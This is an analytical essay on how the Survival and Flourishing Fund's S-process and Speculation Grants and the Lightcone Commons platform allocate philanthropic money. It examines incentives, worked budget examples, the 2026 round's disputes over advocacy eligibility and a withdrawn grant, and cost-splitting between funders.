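This only works if recommenders draw curves that match their opinions. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves at first fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. The colleague extended some of them after the author objected. Another recommender replied that they might be that colleague and that the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the other criticisms. The author also suspected that several recommenders had left the settings for matching pledges at their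 defaults. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the software, corrected the post on other points and promised to interview recommenders about what to improve.

Applicants seem to have learned how to appeal to recommenders too. In 2024 Mowshowitz saw many applicants ask for far more than they had ever spent and tell the kind of story he had described. He didn't regret publishing the list, but he went back through his ratings to reward modest requests. Anyone who publishes how a grant process works faces this problem, though secrecy would help insiders most, since they can ask a friend how the process works.

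The advantage for insiders was harder to correct. There were now more good applicants than Mowshowitz could fund with the roughly $1 million he had to allocate, and he had no more time than in 2021. He read most applications once, and those he investigated further usually got at most a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. He was most confident when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself. He tried to make allowance for applicants without connections but thought he had probably not done enough. The S-process has no special remedy for this. An unusual project can find a champion, but only if one of twelve busy people learns enough about it.

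### Replies to Mowshowitz

A reader who had worked in grantmaking for several years called the 2021 account one of the best things to read on the subject. Another commenter in effect defended champion rules, arguing that if humanity is on course to lose, it should take bets with more varied outcomes, while most ways of deciding as a group favour less varied ones.

Others questioned his judgement of particular applicants. Mowshowitz had written that funders should be deeply sceptical of anyone whose plan for doing good was to get more money or power for people like themselves. A commenter asked whether this also applied to Lightcone, which he admired and which supported his own community. The question was fair because a recommender with a large budget and little time will most easily see the merits of people who think as he does.

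ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, disputed a complaint that it had overestimated the chance of nuclear war and that it had failed to correct the mistake. It later lowered its estimate but still considered its work highly cost-effective. The exchange gave other donors better information, which would not have happened if the recommenders had kept their reasons private.

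Mowshowitz thought the AI Objectives Institute wanted to use AI to impose a political programme, which he considered harmful. A co-founder of the institute also replied, saying that the group was trying to avoid a political agenda and that its early public statements had probably overemphasised one part of its thinking. The two agreed to talk.

The institute applied again in 2024, when Mowshowitz was on the Freedom Track. It received nothing from his track or the Main Track, but it received $419,000 from the Fairness Track and another $119,000 from the synthetic mean, more than any other applicant received from that mean. A few people's enthusiasm was enough to win the institute a champion's money and raise the average.

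## Speculation Grants: budgets that depend on later review

The S-process takes six to eight months from the opening of a round to the announcement of grants. That is too slow for some applicants, so in 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a faster route. It gave about 20 volunteers a combined budget of about $4 million and let each of them approve grants alone, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The fund now calls these volunteers *speculators*. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had some $20 million between them, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The typical budget was $400,000 and the average was around $500,000.

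Each grant is a bet on how the recommenders in the next main round will judge it, because their judgment raises or lowers the speculator's budget.

### Fast decisions, slower payments

Applicants who want money early have to fill in the same long form as everyone else. A speculator can in principle approve a grant within a week of the request, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that most hear back within a few weeks to a month, and that charities wait about another 20 business days for the money. Extra checks can add one to three months. This is slower than Manifund but much faster than the main round.

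The grant counts as an advance on any funding recommended in the main round. If a speculator gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, the fund's imaginary applicant, and the main round then recommends $200,000, Beta gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, Beta keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. Beta can't lose money by accepting an early grant, although the fund warns that a poor evaluation can hurt the reputations of both the grantee and the speculator.

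### How the review changes a budget

The fund records each bet as an *impact future*, by analogy with a stock future, and settles it at the end of the next round. In its example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to Beta.

The fund first uses the recommenders' marginal value functions to work out how much they value Alice's grant, measured in *first dollars*. One first dollar is worth as much as the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round, so no grant can be worth more first dollars than it cost. In the example, Alice's $50,000 grant is worth 33,000 first dollars, or 0.66 first dollars per dollar.

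Tallinn then chooses a *settlement budget*, the total that will go back into the speculators' budgets. The fund divides this by the combined first-dollar value of all the Speculation Grants under review, which gives a multiplier that is the same for everyone. Alice's new budget is:

old budget − grant + (multiplier × value in first dollars)

With a multiplier of 3, this is $200,000 − $50,000 + (3 × $33,000) = $249,000. The table shows her new budget in other cases.

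| Value of the $50,000 grant | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 33,000 first dollars | $183,000 | $199,500 | $249,000 |
| 50,000 first dollars (the maximum) | $200,000 | $225,000 | $300,000 |

Alice breaks even at a multiplier of 50,000 ÷ 33,000, or about 1.52. If the recommenders think her grant was worthless, she loses the whole $50,000 from her budget whatever the multiplier is.

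The programme doesn't have to be as generous as the example suggests, where a multiplier of 3 would return nearly twice what speculators in Alice's position had spent. If Tallinn instead sets the settlement budget equal to the total the speculators gave away, they compete for a fixed sum. Suppose the only other speculator, Carl, also granted $50,000, and the recommenders value his grant at 11,000 first dollars. Alice made three-quarters of the total value, so she gets back $75,000 of the $100,000 and Carl gets $25,000. To keep their budgets, speculators then have to do as well per dollar as the average speculator, however good or bad that average is.

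Tallinn can also shrink the programme by choosing a smaller settlement budget, or let the S-process set the budget. None of this binds him, and the fund says it may change the rules if it notices problems.

### What the rule rewards

An impact future settles at the opinion of a few recommenders, not at a market price as a stock future does. This usually happens within a year, and often before the grantee has finished the work. Timaeus took three years to become part of a $160 million organisation, and a speculator who had backed it at the start would have had their budget adjusted long before that. The rule therefore rewards speculators for agreeing with the recommenders and can shrink their budgets if they disagree.

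Suppose Alice can give $50,000 to a strange project that she thinks is excellent but expects the recommenders to value at 30 cents per dollar. She could instead give it to a decent, familiar project that they would value at 90 cents. With a multiplier of 1.5, the strange project would return $22,500 to her budget and the familiar one $67,500. If she followed her own judgement, she would have $45,000 less for future grants.

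Even if no speculator thinks about this, budgets will move towards people who share the recommenders' taste. The recommenders change from round to round, which makes it harder to please any particular one. But Tallinn has a large say in who they are, so a speculator whose outlook is similar to that of Tallinn's circle should do well in most years.

The rule partly protects against self-dealing. If a speculator is also a recommender, the software excludes that person's values when evaluating their own grants. But speculators can still argue for those grants in meetings, and their colleagues might be reluctant to rate the grants poorly.

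A grant's size also affects the speculator's budget, because recommenders' curves usually fall as an applicant gets more money. Suppose Beta's curve falls in a straight line from $1 for the first dollar to zero at $500,000. The first $50,000 is then worth an average of 95 cents per dollar, but the first $400,000 averages only 60 cents. With a multiplier of 1.5, the smaller grant would add about $21,000 to Alice's budget, and the larger one would reduce it by $40,000. Favoring smaller grants seems reasonable when the main round can supply the rest later, but it discourages speculators from covering the full cost of something urgent.

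The rule can reward a rare, enormous success if the recommenders recognise it, because grants are valued relative to the best dollar in the round. Suppose 20 speculators each grant $50,000, and the recommenders value one grant at a full dollar per dollar and the others at five cents. If the settlement budget is $1 million, the speculator who made the best grant gets back about $513,000.

This can also make reckless grants attractive. A speculator with a one-in-ten chance of being that winner would roughly break even on average, even if the project would be harmful the other nine times. The fund's published formula has no penalty for harm, so a speculator seems to lose no more from a dangerous grant than from a useless one. About 40 people can act alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. The fund expects speculators to tell each other about their decisions, so the others can object,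 but it doesn't describe any way for them to block a grant.

### A reward that nobody can spend on themselves

Alice never receives any money. Her budget is a spreadsheet entry representing how far the fund plans to follow her suggestions. This avoids most of the problems with paying delegates for results, since someone who only wants to get rich has no reason to game the formula. It also means the formula influences only people who want to direct more money later.

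The fund explicitly allows speculators to ignore the incentive and make grants that the main round is unlikely to value. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the first speculators, had $200,000 to grant. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) wrote that he didn't plan to focus on AI risk, because other speculators already covered it well and he didn't expect to have an advantage there. His interests included advanced maths and science teaching for children, endangered species and neglected ways to deal with climate change. He gave readers of his blog a week to suggest small, little-known charities, and said that a one-paragraph pitch would do.

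The fund's list of early Speculation Grants includes eight to programmes such as maths circles, summer schools and a coding course, for a total of $190,000. Aaronson probably made them, though the list doesn't name the speculator behind each grant. A foundation focused on AI would be very unlikely to make these grants, as would a panel worried about human extinction to rate them near the top. If speculators made only grants that increased their budgets, the programme would fund a much narrower range of work.

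More recent grants also show signs of independence. In 2024 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 in Speculation Grants, but the main round's recommendation was only $53,000. The next year speculators gave it another $235,000, and the round's recommendation was $85,000. Either the same people kept backing it despite a poor evaluation, or others were willing to take the same risk.

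### What happened to the budgets

The average budget rose from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $500,000 in early 2025. The increase is not evidence that speculators made good grants. Tallinn chooses the settlement budget, so the total mostly reflects how much he wants to spend this way, and the roughly 20 additional speculators needed starting budgets. The fund does not publish individual budgets or the settlement value of each grant. The average is higher than the typical budget, which suggests that a few people have much more than the rest, but they may have started with more.

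The nearest substitute is to compare Speculation Grants with what the main round recommended for the same applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 82 applicants with both in 2025, and there were 71 in 2024. These are the eight that had received the most from speculators:

| Applicant | Year | Speculation Grants | Round's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 |
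| Secure AI Project | 2025 | $520,000 | $383,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 2025 | $490,000 | $1,022,000 |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University | 2024 | $480,000 | $32,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2025 | $434,000 | $289,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2024 | $420,000 | $513,500 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | 2025 | $340,000 | $220,000 |
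| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $305,000 | $667,000 |

Speculators gave four of these eight more than the recommenders thought they should get, compared with only ten of the other 145. The Australian lab is the clearest miss, at least by the recommenders' standards, and whoever backed it probably lost a large part of their budget. But the size of a recommendation doesn't show how valuable the speculators' grant was. The Center for AI Safety got less in the round than speculators had already given it, yet the recommenders may have thought that its first $289,000 was very well spent.

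Over the two years, speculators gave the listed applicants about $12.5 million, of which only $1.4 million exceeded what the round recommended. The rest, nearly 90%, was therefore an advance on money the applicants would probably have received anyway.

That figure makes the speculators' record look better than it was, because the lists leave out applicants who got a Speculation Grant and then nothing from the round. Since 88 of about 120 proposals got money in 2025, there were probably about 30 such applicants that year. If each had received $40,000, the median for the listed applicants, about a fifth of all the speculators' money in 2025 would have gone beyond what the round recommended. This is still a fairly low share for people whose job is to take risks. It may mean that they choose well or have learned what recommenders like.

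### The ticket to the main round

An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main round, and this function may matter more than speed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that this requirement didn't exist in 2021. Speculators have until two weeks after the application deadline to approve a grant that counts for that round. After that, the applicant has to wait for the next round.

Many Speculation Grants seem to do little more than qualify applicants for the round. In 2024, 21 of the 71 listed applicants had received exactly $10,000, the minimum for entry. Those 21 went on to receive recommendations for about $3.5 million in total, including $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $520,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, neither of which is likely to have needed $10,000 urgently.

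The settlement rule gives speculators little credit for admitting a good applicant. With a multiplier of 1.5, a $10,000 grant can add at most $5,000 to a speculator's budget, even if the applicant then wins $500,000. If the grant fails, the speculator loses up to $10,000. A speculator who cared only about keeping their budget would therefore make a risky grant only if it had at least a two-in-three chance of getting the top rating, assuming it would otherwise be worthless. The formula doesn't reward speculators for admitting riskier applicants, even though doing so helps the fund.

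The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure covers only applications that reached the recommenders, nearly all of which got there because they had a grant, so it isn't an acceptance rate. If 500 organisations applied, speculators backed 120 of them, and recommenders added five more, 96% of the evaluated applications would have a Speculation Grant, but only 24% of applicants would have received one. The acceptance rate depends on how many organisations applied, which the fund doesn't report.

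Only one of about 40 speculators has to be enthusiastic for an applicant to be admitted, so admission also follows a champion rule. But that speculator has to notice the application first. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, whereas the fund describes no such duty for speculators. Applicants who don't get funding receive no feedback, so they can't tell whether 40 people rejected their idea or nobody read it.

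Recommenders can also admit an applicant who has no Speculation Grant, which the fund calls *whitelisting* and says is rare. It made a large difference to the Fairness Track in 2024. Nine of the 80 projects funded that year are listed without a Speculation Grant, so recommenders had presumably whitelisted them. Eight of the nine got money from the Fairness Track, receiving $1.87 million of the $2.26 million it directed, or 83%.

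This is fairly strong evidence that the speculators had a blind spot. They may have known few people in university groups that study the social effects of AI, or thought such work did little to prevent a catastrophe. In 2025 the Fairness Track gave only $5,000 to projects without a Speculation Grant, perhaps partly because two of its three recommenders were also speculators.

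## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran the S-process with nearly twice as much money as the year before, but again with twelve recommenders. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund announced its recommendations on 30 September. According to Manifund, the recommendations totaled $63.1 million across 115 grants by mid-October, after some revisions. The average grant was about $549,000, compared with $390,000 in 2025.

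All of the growth came from a new funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $29.0 million. Tallinn gave $34.1 million, almost exactly as much as in 2025.

When applications opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to give $14 million to $28 million in the round. Tallinn's share alone was more than that, so the estimate would have been too low even without Moskovitz. The fund often gives more than it expects, but the largest earlier miss in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* was in the first half of 2023, when it gave $21 million after estimating $10 million. Misses this large are a problem because applicants use the estimate to decide whether a long application is worth the effort and how much to ask for.

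### How the Freedom Track became the largest

The Main Track has the broadest scope, and the fund planned to give it the most money. The Freedom Track is for projects seeking ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the Fairness Track is for projects seeking ways to use AI to give more power to people who have little.

| | Recommenders | Estimate for 2026 | Directed in 2025 | Directed in 2026 | Per recommender in 2026 |
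|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10M to $20M | $15.0M | $13.5M | $2.2M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $14.0M | $31.2M | $10.4M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $1.8M | $8.0M | $2.7M |
| Synthetic mean | | none | $3.6M | $10.4M | |

The Main Track stayed within its estimate, but the Freedom Track exceeded the upper end of its estimate by $27 million. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed almost half of the round's money. The track had also far exceeded the same estimate in 2025, so the overrun would have been much less surprising to anyone who had seen that year's results.

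The S-process can produce a result like this because the estimates for each track are not budgets, and the funders decide at the end how much to send through each recommender. A larger total can also change the shares a lot. Suppose a funder values the first dollar sent through Ana at 1.0 and the first dollar sent through Ben at 0.8. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $2 million for Ana and $8 million for Ben. With $1 million to give, the funder sends $500,000 through each of them. With $7 million, Ana gets $1.5 million and Ben gets $5.5 million. The shares change because the value of additional money falls more slowly for Ben, even though the funder's opinion of them is the same.

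A second funder has a separate opinion of every recommender, which can change the shares even more. The shares also depend on the recommenders' own curves, since someone who sees good uses for several million dollars at one organisation can use a larger budget than someone whose curves all reach zero early.

Manifund gives no reason for the reversal, and its totals fit very different explanations. Moskovitz may have sent all of his money through the Freedom Track, in which case Tallinn sent only $2.2 million through it, which is within the original estimate. Or Tallinn may have supplied the whole $31.2 million.

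The reversal suggests that one or both funders had a lot of confidence in at least one of three people. It doesn't mean that the fund spent $31 million on freedom, since every track could still consider any eligible application, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026).

### A recommender's complaints

One of the six Main Track recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal* while the round was under way. The author thought the fund did much more good than harm, and guessed that its grants produced over half the value a better system could get from the same money. But they found the process bad for both applicants and recommenders.

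The fund had told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. They also had to evaluate at least 50. The applications were so long that the author thinks they read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Recommenders had a reason to spend more time, since those who did more work tended to end up with larger budgets.

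Thirty hours is very little for this much money. If all twelve recommenders had kept to it, they would have spent 360 hours, or one hour for every $175,000. Paying them $200 an hour to double their time would cost $72,000, about 0.1% of what the round gave away. The extra time would very likely improve the grants by more than it cost.

The author also thought that many recommenders lacked experience and didn't fully understand the curves they were drawing. One colleague's curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, and the author suspected there were subtler mistakes too, especially with matching pledges, which the organisers explained only at the end. This is a serious problem because the software relies only on the curves.

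Most recommenders were new, and nobody was responsible for tracking applicants from year to year. By default, recommenders also didn't see what professional grantmakers knew about an organisation, which exposed them to adverse selection.

Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision, and the main round runs only once a year. A project that needs a year's funding before it can hire anyone may have changed its plans by then.

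These are one recommender's impressions. The author expected most of the others to be less pessimistic, but also predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall. Another recommender in the round endorsed the criticisms.

### The organisers' reply

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the fund's rounds and builds its software, answered in the comments.

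| Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| The software deleted people's changes | SFC's log of every edit showed that one of the author's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. SFC offered the earlier versions back. |
| A bug made it impossible to finish skimming the applications | The bug affected three of about 200 proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. |
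| The work took far more than 30 hours | Recommenders had about 80 more proposals to skim than in 2025, but the required work was otherwise the same, and they had to form opinions on only 50. |
| Confusing AI-generated names replaced the applicants' own | Staff chose the short names by hand, which is hard when many organisations have similar names. |
| Recommenders had poor ways to divide the work | They did divide it, using tools for marking interest and claiming proposals. |
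| Applicants need a second application explaining why they need money quickly | It is part of the same form, and the question about urgency is optional. |
| The form is too long | A shorter form would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete for attention with better ones. |
| Decisions are slow | Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May. |
| SFC doesn't interview users | It does, and would like to do more. |

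SFC was in a good position to know how the names were chosen and how many proposals the bug affected, so these corrections are credible. The defence of the long form is weaker, because length discourages busy people with good projects as well as people with weak ones. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found the fund's form much easier but noticed many near-duplicate questions. Removing those would save applicants time without attracting many more low-effort applications.

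The reply also left the most important complaints largely unanswered. SFC didn't dispute that some curves didn't reflect their authors' views, or that recommenders lacked information other funders had. It promised to collect feedback and interview recommenders as the round ended, which could help with both problems.

### Problems that better software might not fix

Some of the objections concern the S-process itself. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that the fund can't handle private matters, coordinate properly with other funders or steer its grantees, and refers readers to *Considerations against S-process philanthropy* for details. It adds that the fund could overcome some of these problems but doesn't.

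Applications are difficult to keep private because a dozen part-time recommenders read them and the fund publishes the results. Grantees are difficult to steer because a recommender's job ends with the round, while a programme officer can keep talking to a grantee for years. Coordination with other foundations is difficult because nobody, including the recommenders, knows the size of the grants until the end, so an applicant can't tell another foundation how much it still needs.

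Poor coordination between donors can waste much of a grant's effect. Suppose an organisation needs $1 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, will pay whatever is missing. If the S-process gives it $300,000, Good Ventures pays only $700,000, and the organisation still ends up with $1 million. The grant in effect funds whatever Good Ventures does with the $300,000 it saves. The post says that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund, but that recommenders give this too little attention.

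Moskovitz's arrival complicates this further, because his money in the round may go to organisations that his foundation would have funded anyway. Those organisations would then get the same money, only more slowly. His money adds most when recommenders use it for projects that his foundation's advisers would miss or turn down.

The post also credits the design with leaving power to the funders, who decide last. But this also means nobody can promise an applicant anything early. The author hoped the funders would move to Habryka's rival platform, Lightcone Commons, if it proved better.

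### The dispute over advocacy

During the round, the organisers tried out new eligibility rules that would exclude many advocacy projects. The recommender who wrote the post found the rules confusing and complained that they wasted evaluation time, left applicants uncertain and could prevent good grants.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, conceded much of this on 9 September. In a statement that Manifund quotes, he wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some recommenders. SFC had also declined to carry forward some applications that recommenders wanted to fund.

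SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Few donors would object to the rule about violence, and it is fairly easy to apply. The rule about public debate is much vaguer. Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Winning any of these would probably take a political campaign, and campaigns often make their opponents angry. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a particular campaign informs or inflames the public.

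SFC set up a panel of outside organisations, which it had worked with or recommended for funding, to advise on disputed cases. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the organisations reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC then made its own decision.

At first, however, SFC had told speculators and recommenders that the panel would vote to approve or veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake, which he attributed to confusion inside the company about the panel's role. The distinction matters less to applicants because SFC can refuse to handle a grant with or without the panel.

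Four of the panel's nine members agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC usually tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders see who gave each one.

This secrecy helps members be frank. But SFC particularly wants advice from groups working in the same area as the proposed grant, which may be competing with the applicant for money, staff or attention. An applicant can't answer a rival's objection without knowing that the rival made it. Recommenders can't discount the objection either, because they see only the count. SFC could reduce this problem by publishing the panel's reasons without names and requiring members to sit out cases involving direct competitors.

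In October, the fund withdrew a published recommendation for a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Three days after announcing the recommendation, it said that public statements of his had come to its attention that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. The round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, but other revisions may account for some of that.

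The advocacy rules concern what a grant would pay for, but the fund said it withdrew this grant because of what the grantee had said. A recommender can try to predict whether a project will do harm, but it is much harder to predict which public statements a funder will find intolerable, especially if the funder hasn't seen them yet.

### How independent can recommenders be?

The case for letting funders and administrators refuse grants is strong. The money belongs to the funders, and SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. If a grant ends in scandal, journalists will name Tallinn, Moskovitz and the fund, but they may never learn which recommender championed the grant. Two of the twelve recommenders in 2026 were anonymous. A recommender can therefore put other people's reputations at risk with little danger to their own.

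The S-process also needs this kind of safeguard, because its champion rule exposes it to the unilateralist's curse. The panel looked at no more than about a sixth of the proposals, so it did not scrutinize most grants.

But people whose reputations are at risk will tend to refuse grants that are merely embarrassing as well as harmful ones. Political work is the most likely to be affected. Part of the reason for having twelve recommenders is to fund things that most people in the field dislike, and this works poorly if the same small company must accept every grant. A recommender who expects a refusal may stop investigating advocacy, and then the published grants will no longer show what the recommenders would have chosen.

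SFC's veto also differs from the one in economic models of delegation, where the veto belongs to the donor whose money is at stake. SFC is an intermediary with its own reputation and staff, and it may be more cautious than either funder. A funder who disagrees with a refusal could presumably pay the applicant directly, but would first have to notice the refusal.

Recommenders could still criticise the fund in public, at least in part. One commenter on the post couldn't recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job. Another thought a private note might have been kinder, given the damage to the fund's reputation. But the recommender who endorsed the post said the fund had suggested holding off on writing about their greatest concern until it settled a policy, probably the one on eligibility, in September. This was much milder than a ban, but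 it came while the funders were still deciding the grants, when public criticism could have made the most difference.

A right to refuse grants seems reasonable if the organisers use it early and explain it. Most of the damage in 2026 came from changing the rules after people had applied and recommenders had started work. SFC could publish its rules before the next round opens and check disputed proposals before recommenders spend hours on them. With the applicants' permission, it could also list the recommended grants it declines to handle, so that other donors could consider them. SFC has reason to settle this soon because it expects to refuse more grants if AI makes the world more chaotic.

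## Lightcone Commons: many funders sharing evaluators and costs

The S-process began as a tool for one rich donor, and Habryka first tried to open it to others in 2023. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran a round called Lightspeed Grants, in which people could request between $5,000 and $5 million through an application meant to take an hour or two. About five evaluators assessed the requests, and Tallinn was again the main funder. Lightcone budgeted $5 million for the round and planned to budget probably more for later ones, but it never ran another. When asked why on a forum, Habryka said that the work didn't seem to pay well, and that handing out millions of dollars was awkward while FTX was suing Lightcone. The round had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's own, and Lightcone had paid five evaluators $20,000 each.

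Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, charges fees, so it can pay for itself if enough money passes through it. It also brings together many funders, which raises the question of who pays when several of them want to fund the same project. That question hardly came up while Tallinn was paying for nearly everything.

### Splitting the bill

Every funder and evaluator on the platform enters a *funding order*, which shows where they would send each successive dollar if they had to spend the money alone. Evaluators rank projects, and funders can rank projects, evaluators or both.

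People who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose Dana has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while Eli has a budget of $5 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. Dana pays two-thirds of the first $100,000, or about $66,700, and Eli pays the other $33,300. Eli then covers the last $50,000 alone. His total is about $83,300, more than Dana's, because he wanted the project to get more money.

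Evaluators who recommend the same project split its cost in the same way, and so do funders who follow the same evaluator. An evaluator's budget therefore covers more projects than it seems to, so Lightcone advises evaluators to rank many more projects than their budgets could cover alone.

### Why every funder wants to be last

Investors like to get into a good company early, when shares are cheap, but donors have an incentive to wait. As Lightcone Commons explains, a donor who waits for others to pay has more money left for things no other donor cares about.

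In the example, Dana could hide her interest and leave Eli to pay the whole $150,000, much as a recommender can in the S-process. But Eli could do the same. Suppose they have equal budgets, a project needs $100,000, and both think a dollar does 1.5 times as much good there as at their next-best option. The table shows how much each gains, in thousands of dollars' worth of next-best grants.

| | Eli is honest | Eli holds back |
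|---|---|---|
| Dana is honest | Dana 100, Eli 100 | Dana 50, Eli 150 |
| Dana holds back | Dana 150, Eli 50 | Dana 0, Eli 0 |

When two funders want the same project to succeed, each would most like the other to pay, but would rather pay alone than see the project fail. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Habryka complained in 2023 about "donor-chicken", in which funders wait to see who will pay first and the applicant spends months not knowing whether to hire anyone.

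Lightcone Commons limits this in several ways. Funders can read almost all the evaluations and simulate how the costs would be split before they commit any money. If the evaluator Dana trusts most praises a project and she still offers nothing, Eli can ask her why. If a funder changes their budget or order near the end of a round, all the others get a chance to respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their final grants. Dana therefore can't withdraw at the last minute and leave Eli to cover the costs. If funders keep revising without reaching agreement, Habryka will try to arrange a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder. Once the grants are final, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

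Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, argues that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, which defeats the purpose. He is one of the paid evaluators, but his view carries some weight because he has also taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. He is probably right about blatant cases. A mild understatement is much harder to spot because it looks like a lukewarm opinion. The ban on defaulters doesn't help here, since it applies to people who break promises and Dana never made one.

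Funders can also lower their share by bringing less money, so splitting costs in proportion to budgets is only as fair as the budgets themselves. If Dana puts only $5 million into the round and gives away the other $5 million privately, she pays half of the first $100,000 instead of two-thirds, even if her funding order is honest. At launch, Tallinn planned to contribute $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, so Tallinn would have paid two-thirds of anything they both wanted, although Moskovitz gives away far more in total. Moskovitz had a good reason to start small, since he was trying out a new platform and planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

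Tallinn also protected himself in a more traditional way by making his $10 million conditional on $10 million from other funders. The others on the launch list planned to give about $14.3 million in total, but without Moskovitz they would have fallen slightly short of the required $10 million.

Even honest funders can miss a split of their money that both would prefer under this rule. Suppose Dana and Eli each have $100,000 and a favourite project that the other considers worthless. Both think a third project does 80% as much good per dollar as their own favourite. Each ranks their favourite first, so the third project gets nothing, and each of them gets $100,000 worth of good by their own standards. If each had put $50,000 into the third project and the rest into their favourite, each would have got $130,000 worth, with $50,000 from their favourite and $80,000 from the third project. They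 could still agree to this by talking, but the software won't suggest it. Lightcone admits that the algorithm isn't perfect and calls it "good enough", which seems fair for a rule that people can understand in a minute.

### No vetoes

Funders and evaluators can't block each other's grants. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to criticise each other's plans and still split the cost of whatever they both like. Lightcone can send out the money through its charity or its company. It may refuse to do so for a particular grant, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly. SFC's refusals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more effect because they stopped some recommended applications from going forward.

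A single funder can therefore pay for a harmful project, as it could without the platform. The platform helps such a project reach many funders at once, but it also shows each funder the other evaluators' objections before it sends any money. For a funder who reads the objections, this is probably better than deciding alone.

### What the fees reward

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders send through them, and the platform takes 3%. Funders pay both fees on top of their grants, so $1 million in grants costs $1.05 million. Lightcone charges the 3% even when funders send the money themselves, but gives discounts to those who move large amounts. Funders who bring their own employees as evaluators can redirect or waive the 2%.

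The fee is the same whichever project gets the money, so evaluators have no financial reason to prefer one applicant over another of the same size. They do have a reason to win funders' trust, because their income depends on how much money funders send through them. Funders decide that long before anyone can tell whether the grants worked. Clear explanations and good judgement will attract money, but so will fame, confidence and agreeing with the richest funder in the round, since one funder with $10 million is worth as much to an evaluator as 100 funders with $100,000 each.

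Percentage fees also discourage evaluators from telling funders to keep their money. An evaluator can earn $20,000 more by recommending another $1 million in grants, but earns nothing for saying that the remaining applicants are poor. Lightcone has the same incentive because its fee also depends on how much money moves.

At full rates, evaluators would earn up to $900,000 from a $45 million round. Split equally among 15 people, that is $60,000 each, three times what Lightspeed Grants paid. The actual average will be lower because of discounts and because some funders choose projects directly, and the money may be divided very unevenly. Lightcone tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and 20 to 30 hours per round. Someone paid $60,000 for 160 hours, twice the top of those estimates, would earn $375 an hour. This should attract people whom an honorarium wouldn't,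 and it pays enough for evaluators to work carefully, though they would receive the fee even if they didn't.

Mowshowitz also worries that the role could distort what he and other evaluators hear and believe, though he hasn't noticed this at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He reminds himself that people trust him with grants because he spends most of his time trying to understand things and writing about them, and that he would lose what makes him useful if he spent that time trying to direct more money.

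### Direct grantors and shared applications

Projects that can't wait for a round can go to a *direct grantor*, someone a funder has given a budget for immediate grants. The funder can check each grant personally, have Lightcone's staff go through a short checklist, or let the grantor act without review.

If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $60,000, $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $50,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower. Lightcone encourages funders to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses funding, and to give more to grantors whose choices later look excellent. Each funder decides on these adjustments, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund calculates its speculators' new budgets with a formula.

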